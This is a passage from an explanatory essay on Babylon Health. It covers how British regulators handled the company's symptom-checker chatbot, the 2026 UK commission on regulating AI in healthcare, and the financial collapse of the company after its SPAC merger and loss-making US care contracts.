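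The disclaimer in the small print would have been honest and useful if Babylon had always described the chatbot as listing conditions that might explain a symptom. Such a list is less than a diagnosis, which normally involves an examination and someone who takes responsibility for the conclusion. But a patient who had heard that the AI matched doctors had little reason to treat its suggestions as mere information.

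The MHRA could take this up under British device law, which defines a device's intended purpose by what the maker says on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. A disclaimer therefore doesn't automatically override an advertisement. Software intended for direct diagnosis could fall into Class IIa, the next class up, where an independent body has to assess the device. The rules were written largely with hardware in mind, and it was arguable whether Babylon's chatbot belonged in that class. But the company used the word "diagnosis" in its publicity to attract business, while relying on its small print to avoid the stricter regulation that could come with it.

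### Inspectors and the advertising regulator

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) could inspect Babylon as a provider of care, but not as a maker of software. In December 2017 Babylon asked the High Court to stop the CQC from publishing a critical report on its private video service, but the attempt failed and the report came out that month. The inspectors' concerns included prescribing and the sharing of information with patients' own GPs. McCartney noticed that they had written nothing about the reliability of the app that directed people to and from those consultations. In 2019 inspectors rated the GP at Hand practice "good" overall.

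The CQC's criticism in 2017 and its better rating in 2019 don't show whether the chatbot was safe, because the CQC was judging how doctors and managers ran a medical service. The General Medical Council's role was similarly limited, because it regulates individual doctors.

In October 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, ruled that advertisements for GP at Hand were misleading because they did not make clear that people would have to leave their existing GP practice to use the service. Patients could therefore lose a familiar doctor without expecting to. The ruling did not address the claim that software could diagnose as well as a doctor.

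Babylon could therefore truthfully cite a register entry, a good inspection result and some NHS testing, though that testing was very limited if the company meant the 111 pilot. None of the bodies involved had independently established how often the chatbot missed an emergency.

### The MHRA's letter and the European rules

The MHRA began analysing safety concerns about the chatbot in 2018. Its officials met Watkins in October 2020, and in December Duncan McPherson, the agency's clinical director for devices, wrote to him: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." The letter became public in March 2021, when The Independent published Shaun Lintern's report, *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*.

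The sentence partly vindicated Watkins, since the responsible regulator was taking seriously what Babylon had dismissed as trolling, but it was not a ruling that the chatbot had broken the law. McPherson also wrote that several of the issues fell outside the MHRA's remit, and that confidentiality kept the agency from saying more about any specific investigation.

Babylon replied that it did not believe the MHRA had made any public statement about its product's safety or compliance, or imposed any penalty. But the agency's confidentiality rules made a public statement unlikely whatever it thought, and the lack of a penalty is weaker evidence that the product was safe when the regulator believes that parts of the problem lie beyond its powers. The company also told Lintern that it had passed multiple independent assessments in three years and went further than most of its British competitors.

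McPherson's letter also mentioned stricter rules that were no longer due to take effect. Lintern described these as powers that would have classed software like Babylon's as a medical device. It already was one, so the rules would have changed only its device class.

The stricter rules came from the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. It puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Makers of software in these classes cannot rely on their own assessment alone, and an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess the device and the company's quality controls.

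The regulation was due to apply fully from May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Britain's post-Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, five months before the new date. Great Britain therefore kept its 2002 regulations, based on the older European rules, while Northern Ireland followed the new ones. Without the delay, the stricter rules would have applied in Britain before the transition ended.

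Even without Brexit, the chatbot might not have needed an outside assessment and a new certificate immediately, because the EU gave makers of existing Class I software several more years to comply, provided they didn't change it significantly. Babylon said in 2021 that it was applying for European certification, although British law no longer required it. This counts in the company's favour, but an application is only the start of an assessment.

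### The reforms of 2026

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises its finding that many AI products enter the market as self-declared Class I devices, which leaves a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. The commission said that some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them.

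A new classification system would probably be the most important change for a symptom checker like Babylon's. The commission wants one that considers clinical risk and addresses the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I, while staying proportionate for low-risk products. Software used to decide whether someone with chest pain should go to hospital is a strong candidate for a higher class. The details are still undecided, and makers will no doubt argue about which products belong in a higher class.

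Other recommendations cover what happens after launch. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed staged authorisation to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first operate under close supervision and get fuller permission once it had proved safe in practice. It would be monitored for as long as it was in use. The public could look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. With such a system, Watkins might have been able to find out what Babylon's 20 errors were. The commission also recommended fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and better ways to report faults.

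These measures suit software that a hospital or GP practice buys better than an app that someone downloads at home. HTN describes staged deployment through healthcare providers that can show they are ready to use AI, and contracts that divide responsibility between the provider and the manufacturer. A person using a chatbot alone has no such provider to supervise it, so their protection depends largely on whether the law treats the chatbot as a medical device.

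General-purpose chatbots make this harder because a company that sells one can say the chatbot has no medical purpose, even though it will answer a question about chest pain. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from the agency's programme for testing AI devices with their makers, recognises that a manufacturer's intentions do not always determine what a language model produces, especially without guardrails. Nearly one in ten people were using AI chatbots for health advice by December 2025, according to the *Non-technical summary* (2025) published with a government call for evidence.

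Babylon's product was plainly meant for health, and the argument was about whether it diagnosed. With a general assistant, the first question is whether it is meant for health use at all. The commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device to make clearer when software falls under the rules. This could cover some general-purpose chatbots, for example those their makers promote for health advice, but the recommendation doesn't by itself make every chatbot that answers medical questions a device. If the test remains the maker's stated purpose, a company could still avoid the rules with a disclaimer, even if millions of people use its product for medical advice.

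The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but this did not change the law. In *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices as they develop. The agency will begin consulting in 2027 on which products count as AI-enabled devices and how to classify them. The government has committed only to "exploring" staged authorisation, and plans to publish a timetable for all 44 recommendations by spring 2027. Until new rules take effect, a company whose symptom checker fits the existing Class I rules can still put it on the British market on its own declaration, as Babylon did.

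## Why the company failed

Babylon closed because it ran out of money, not because a regulator stopped it. Its revenue grew fourteenfold between 2020 and 2022, but nearly all of the growth came from American contracts that required it to pay for patients' medical care. That care cost almost as much as the contracts brought in.

### From the 2019 funding round to insolvency

In August 2019 Babylon raised $550 million, which Sifted calls the biggest digital health funding round in Europe. *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence* (Kampmann, 2024) puts the sum at $380 million. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund supplied more than $190 million. Another investor was Centene, a large American health insurer that later became one of Babylon's main customers. The deal valued Babylon at $2 billion when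 its annual revenue was about $16 million.

Babylon agreed on 3 June 2021 to merge with Alkuri Global, a SPAC (Babylon, *Proxy Statement/Prospectus*, 2021). A SPAC raises cash before it has found a company to merge with, so its shareholders can ask for their money back when it proposes a deal. According to SPACInsider's *Alkuri Global Acquisition Corp*, Babylon expected up to $575 million from the merger, with $345 million held by Alkuri and $230 million from private investors. A further $200 million was to come from selling debt to the investment firm AlbaCore Capital.

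Most of Alkuri's shareholders took their money back. The private investors paid $224 million, according to Babylon's annual report, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2023). The company's announcement, carried in DOTmed's *Babylon completes $4.2 billion merger with Alkuri Global*, gave the total as about $460 million, including AlbaCore's loan. Subtracting the loan and the private investment leaves roughly $36 million from Alkuri, about a tenth of what it had held. Babylon therefore received some $315 million less than it could have, which fits the "$300m hole" that Sifted reported. A year later, Babylon's shares were worth 37 cents each.

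In 2022 Babylon had revenue of $1.11 billion and an operating loss of $369.8 million. Its net loss was smaller, at $221.4 million, mainly because of a $192.7 million paper gain. The gain arose because Babylon owed some shareholders extra shares if its share price rose, and that obligation shrank as the price fell.

AlbaCore lent Babylon another $100 million in March 2022, then made two emergency loans of up to $34.5 million each in March and May 2023. Babylon received at most $30 million from each emergency loan because AlbaCore deducted a discount in advance. The interest rate was 12 percentage points above a benchmark. Babylon's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors dated 10 May, set out a plan for AlbaCore to take over the business without a shareholder vote or any payment to shareholders.

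In June the plan changed to a merger with MindMaze, a Swiss company that AlbaCore also backed and that sold digital therapy for neurological conditions. Centene's health plans then told Babylon they would not renew their contracts, which had supplied nearly half of its 2022 revenue (Healthcare Dive, 2023). Days later, on 7 August, Babylon announced in another *Form 8-K* (2023) that the MindMaze merger would not go ahead, that nobody had committed to further funding and that it was leaving its core American business.

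Accounts of the bankruptcy give different dates, partly because Babylon went through separate proceedings in the US and Britain. On 9 August 2023, two American subsidiaries filed for Chapter 7, the US procedure for closing a company and selling its assets. In Britain, The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2023) records that administrators, who take control of insolvent companies, were appointed to Babylon Group Holdings on 30 August. They also took over Babylon Partners, which held the symptom checker and the other AI tools, according to Sifted. Powell dates the bankruptcy to 5 September, which matches neither set of proceedings.

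The administrators announced at the same time that eMed, an American company that sells home testing kits, had bought Babylon's British clinical business. Kampmann, citing the administrators' report, gives the price as £500,000. The administrators told Pulse (*GP at Hand 'not impacted' by Babylon UK insolvency*) that Babylon could not sell GP at Hand because the practice belonged to a separate partnership of GPs. eMed had bought the practice's subcontractor, Babylon Healthcare Services, which GP at Hand's *Our Partnerships* lists under eMed's name. Several early reports, such as Davies's *Online healthcare company Babylon places two units into administration* (2023), said the sale included GP at Hand, and Powell repeats this.

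### Patients, shareholders and creditors

About 100,000 NHS patients in London kept their practice, which was renamed eMed GP at Hand. The local NHS body said their care would stay the same, according to Pulse's *Former Babylon NHS arm changes its name to eMed GP at Hand*. Patients in Birmingham had already lost the service in November 2022, when Babylon closed its operation there as unprofitable. Babylon had worked in Rwanda since 2016 and was winding down its service there by August 2023, according to a Forbes report cited by Healthcare Dive. Its American members, who numbered 261,000 at the end of 2022, had to move to other providers.

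Shareholders got nothing. The two American subsidiaries each owed between $100 million and $500 million to hundreds of creditors, and unsecured creditors could expect no payment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Babylon Health files for bankruptcy*. AlbaCore was a secured creditor, but it probably lost most of the more than $300 million it had put in. Sifted calculated in October 2023 that the parts of Babylon sold by then had raised less than $7 million.

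### Why GP at Hand lost money

If the NHS pays a practice a fixed £100 a year for each patient and each appointment costs the practice £20, a patient who books two appointments a year leaves £60 for the app, premises and other staff, while one who books five leaves nothing. A former senior employee told Sifted that the real payment was about £100. Kampmann gives an average for England of about £155 in 2019/20. The NHS pays less for young adults than for old people, which may explain the difference.

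A 2019 evaluation by the research company Ipsos MORI found that GP at Hand's patients were younger and healthier than other GP patients, which should have made them cheap to look after. But it also found that they used the service "more than would be expected", as Powell quotes it, and that they used urgent care and hospitals more than expected. This isn't very surprising, since people who wanted frequent appointments had the most reason to join a practice that offered one within two hours, and little discouraged them from booking again.

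The software was supposed to keep this demand down. About 55% of patients used the symptom checker, but they didn't think it replaced a consultation. This wasn't a controlled test, so the same patients might have booked even more appointments without the checker, but the findings show no sign of the large saving that the business needed. In 2022 Parsa said that Babylon had to be "super careful" about expanding in Britain because it lost money on every patient. Pulse reported that profits from private customers were supporting the NHS service.

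The former employee also told Sifted that GP at Hand had saved the NHS money. The evaluation's findings on hospital use cast doubt on that claim, as does the £22 million shortfall in Hammersmith and Fulham, which Powell attributes partly to payments to the practice. The borough had to fund patients who lived all over London.

Babylon also tried to sell its technology to hospitals. It signed a deal with the main hospital trust in Birmingham in 2019 and a ten-year agreement with Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust in 2020. The Wolverhampton trust's *Digital Partnering* calls the agreement a "Population Based Collaboration Agreement". An executive at one NHS trust told Kampmann that training enough staff would take years, and that AI was the only thing a trust could bring in sooner.

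The Wolverhampton project was meant to give some 300,000 people an app that linked GP and hospital care, and 5,000 signed up, according to Powell. Babylon ended both contracts in 2022, saying it had to focus on more profitable work, pharmaphorum reported in *Two Babylon Health divisions have been sold to eMed*.

### The American contracts

In the United States, Babylon took on the same kind of risk on a much larger scale. Health insurers paid it a fixed monthly sum for each member and made it responsible for some or all of that member's medical costs, including care from hospitals and specialists. Babylon kept all or part of any money left over and covered all or part of any shortfall. The industry calls this "value-based care". Most of the members were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

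| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $79.3m | $320.8m | $1,109.7m |
| Share from software licences | 31.0% | 18.7% | 2.6% |
| Medical claims as a share of value-based care revenue | 96.5% | 100.4% | 99.1% |
| Operating loss | $201.0m | $312.7m | $369.8m |

In 2022 Babylon's value-based care contracts brought in $1,026 million, and the medical claims came to $1,017 million. That left $9 million, plus $83 million in other income from appointments and software, to cover the $418 million Babylon spent on its own clinicians, technology, research, sales and administration. At that level of spending, it would have had to cut its members' medical bills by about a third to break even. MobiHealthNews' *Babylon reports Q2 revenue growth driven by value-based care sector* reported a plan to save up to $100 million a year, but even with all those savings the bills would have had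 to fall by more than a fifth.

A symptom checker was unlikely to reduce hospital costs. It might save a GP appointment, but one long hospital stay can cost more than a year's payments for several members. Babylon also planned to prevent illness by monitoring members and coaching them through the app, which had a better chance of reducing those costs, but only if people used it. A former senior employee told Sifted that many patients in Missouri had no smartphone or had one that could not run the app. Babylon had to build a web version and send staff door to door to sign people up, at an extra cost of $3 million to $5 million.

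The best evidence for Babylon's approach is that claims fell slightly, from 100.4% of revenue in 2021 to 99.1% in 2022. The company attributed this largely to closer contact with members and to the effect of new contracts. It also expected existing contracts to become more profitable, so it reduced the money it had set aside for future losses. Both are encouraging, but the fall in claims combines any effect of the service with changes in the contracts, and the improvement in profitability was only a forecast.

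The billion dollars of revenue is also a poor measure of demand for Babylon's technology. Babylon counted each full payment as its own revenue, although it owed nearly all of it to other providers, and the payments did not depend on whether members used the app. Software licences brought in $28.9 million in 2022, down from $60.1 million in 2021, but the 2021 figure included a one-off $28.4 million for a licence to the Canadian company Telus. Without that sum, software sales were almost flat while total revenue more than tripled. Babylon spent $79.2 million on research and development in 2022, nearly three times what it earned from licences.

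### Was it the technology, the expansion or the valuation?

Hugh Harvey, Babylon's former regulatory specialist, blames the company's failure on its technology. He told Sifted that Babylon raised money and signed contracts "on the promise that AI tech was going to work", and that the technology never did. Other former staff described tools that did not share information. For instance, if a user told the symptom checker that they smoked, a separate tool for estimating disease risk did not receive the answer.

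Harvey left in 2017, so he did not see the later software from the inside, and Babylon's 2020 study suggests that the software had become fairly good at diagnosing written cases. But the business also needed the software to reduce how much care people used, and Babylon never showed that it did so by anything like the necessary amount. Harvey's explanation holds up well on that narrower point.

Parsa put more weight on the listing, which he called his "biggest mistake" in a 2022 interview with Sifted, though he said some of his investors had also wanted it. Several former employees blame the expansion instead. One said the company had products in "20 or 30 verticals", meaning separate lines of business, across Asia, Africa, North America and Britain. Under a $100 million deal with the insurer Prudential, Babylon had to translate its app into several languages and hire local doctors to adapt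 the chatbot to local diseases. These employees thought Babylon would have been fine if it had concentrated on one product.

This explanation is partly right. The private side of the British business made enough money to support GP at Hand, and eMed thought the clinical business was worth buying. A smaller Babylon selling video appointments might well have survived. The listing matters less than Parsa suggested, because the missing $315 million would have covered less than a year of operating losses at the 2022 rate. The money would have given him more time to cut costs and renegotiate contracts, but Babylon would still have needed savings that the contracts had not yet produced.

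Kampmann attributes Babylon's rapid expansion to investors who made a "fetish" of AI. He draws on Marx and on 81 interviews with investors, doctors, officials and others to argue that these investors saw the chatbot as a machine that would improve by itself as it collected data, and overlooked the doctors and engineers whose work it depended on. One investor, Vostok New Ventures, wrote that the company with the most data would make the best diagnoses and so attract more customers and more data. An interviewee at Babylon's office said the company could serve more patients at "almost zero marginal costs" by renting more servers. In practice, Babylon increased its number of clinicians almost eightfold between 2019 and 2021.

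Powell reaches a similar conclusion by studying how Babylon and the press described the company. She blames "blitzscaling", the Silicon Valley strategy of growing as fast as possible and worrying about profit later. Parsa gave his senior staff copies of the book that popularised the term, and Powell quotes him as saying, "We've been spending money like there is no tomorrow".

A former senior leader told Sifted that Parsa had privately agreed to focus on one area, but felt he could not do so publicly because of what he had promised investors. Babylon was valued at $2 billion on $16 million of revenue, which would have been hard to justify for a modest video clinic. Few people could stop Parsa, who held 83.1% of the votes after the listing, according to Kampmann.

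Kampmann's explanation fits the 2019 funding round better than the 2021 listing. By 2021 Babylon was growing mainly through its American contracts, so the $4.2 billion valuation probably owed as much to their revenue as to the chatbot. Low interest rates had also pushed investors towards unprofitable companies of every kind, as Kampmann acknowledges. Most of Alkuri's shareholders took their cash back, which suggests that confidence in Babylon was already limited when its valuation peaked.

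Babylon's contracts and spending directly caused its failure. The company agreed to pay for the care of hundreds of thousands of people before showing it could make that care cheaper. Its exaggerated claims for the software contributed by making the savings look likely to investors, and perhaps to its own managers.

### The Theranos comparison

Critics have compared Babylon to Theranos, the American blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was convicted in 2022 of defrauding investors. MedCity News ran a headline suggesting that Parsa "Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes". Kampmann, who does not mention Theranos, writes that Babylon's publicity sometimes contained "outright lies", and an academic he interviewed used similar language about the company's claims.

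At the 2018 launch, Parsa showed a video of someone getting a diagnosis through a new video-call service and told the audience, "None of this is a show, all of this will be in the market". Two former senior employees told Sifted that a marketing firm had made the video as a mock-up. One of them said that Babylon had built several of the parts but that the service as a whole did not exist. Parsa's words can be read as a promise about a future product, but an audience could easily have thought the video showed a working product.

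The cases are otherwise quite different. Theranos hid that it was running many of its tests on other companies' machines. Babylon published its diagnostic study, including ratings that placed its software below most of the doctors, and its patients got appointments with qualified GPs. By 2023 it was also warning investors in its filings about its "unproven digital-first approach". Its publicity was often misleading, but exaggeration alone does not prove that anyone knowingly deceived others, which fraud requires.

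No court or regulator appears to have found fraud at Babylon. The Advertising Standards Authority's ruling on GP at Hand's advertisements was a much less serious finding. There also appear to be no widely reported lawsuits over the collapse by shareholders or by the Chapter 7 bankruptcy trustee, who can sue former directors. Such claims can be settled with little publicity, so the lack of reports does not clear anyone. Parsa has since founded another health company, Quadrivia, which is developing an AI assistant for clinicians.
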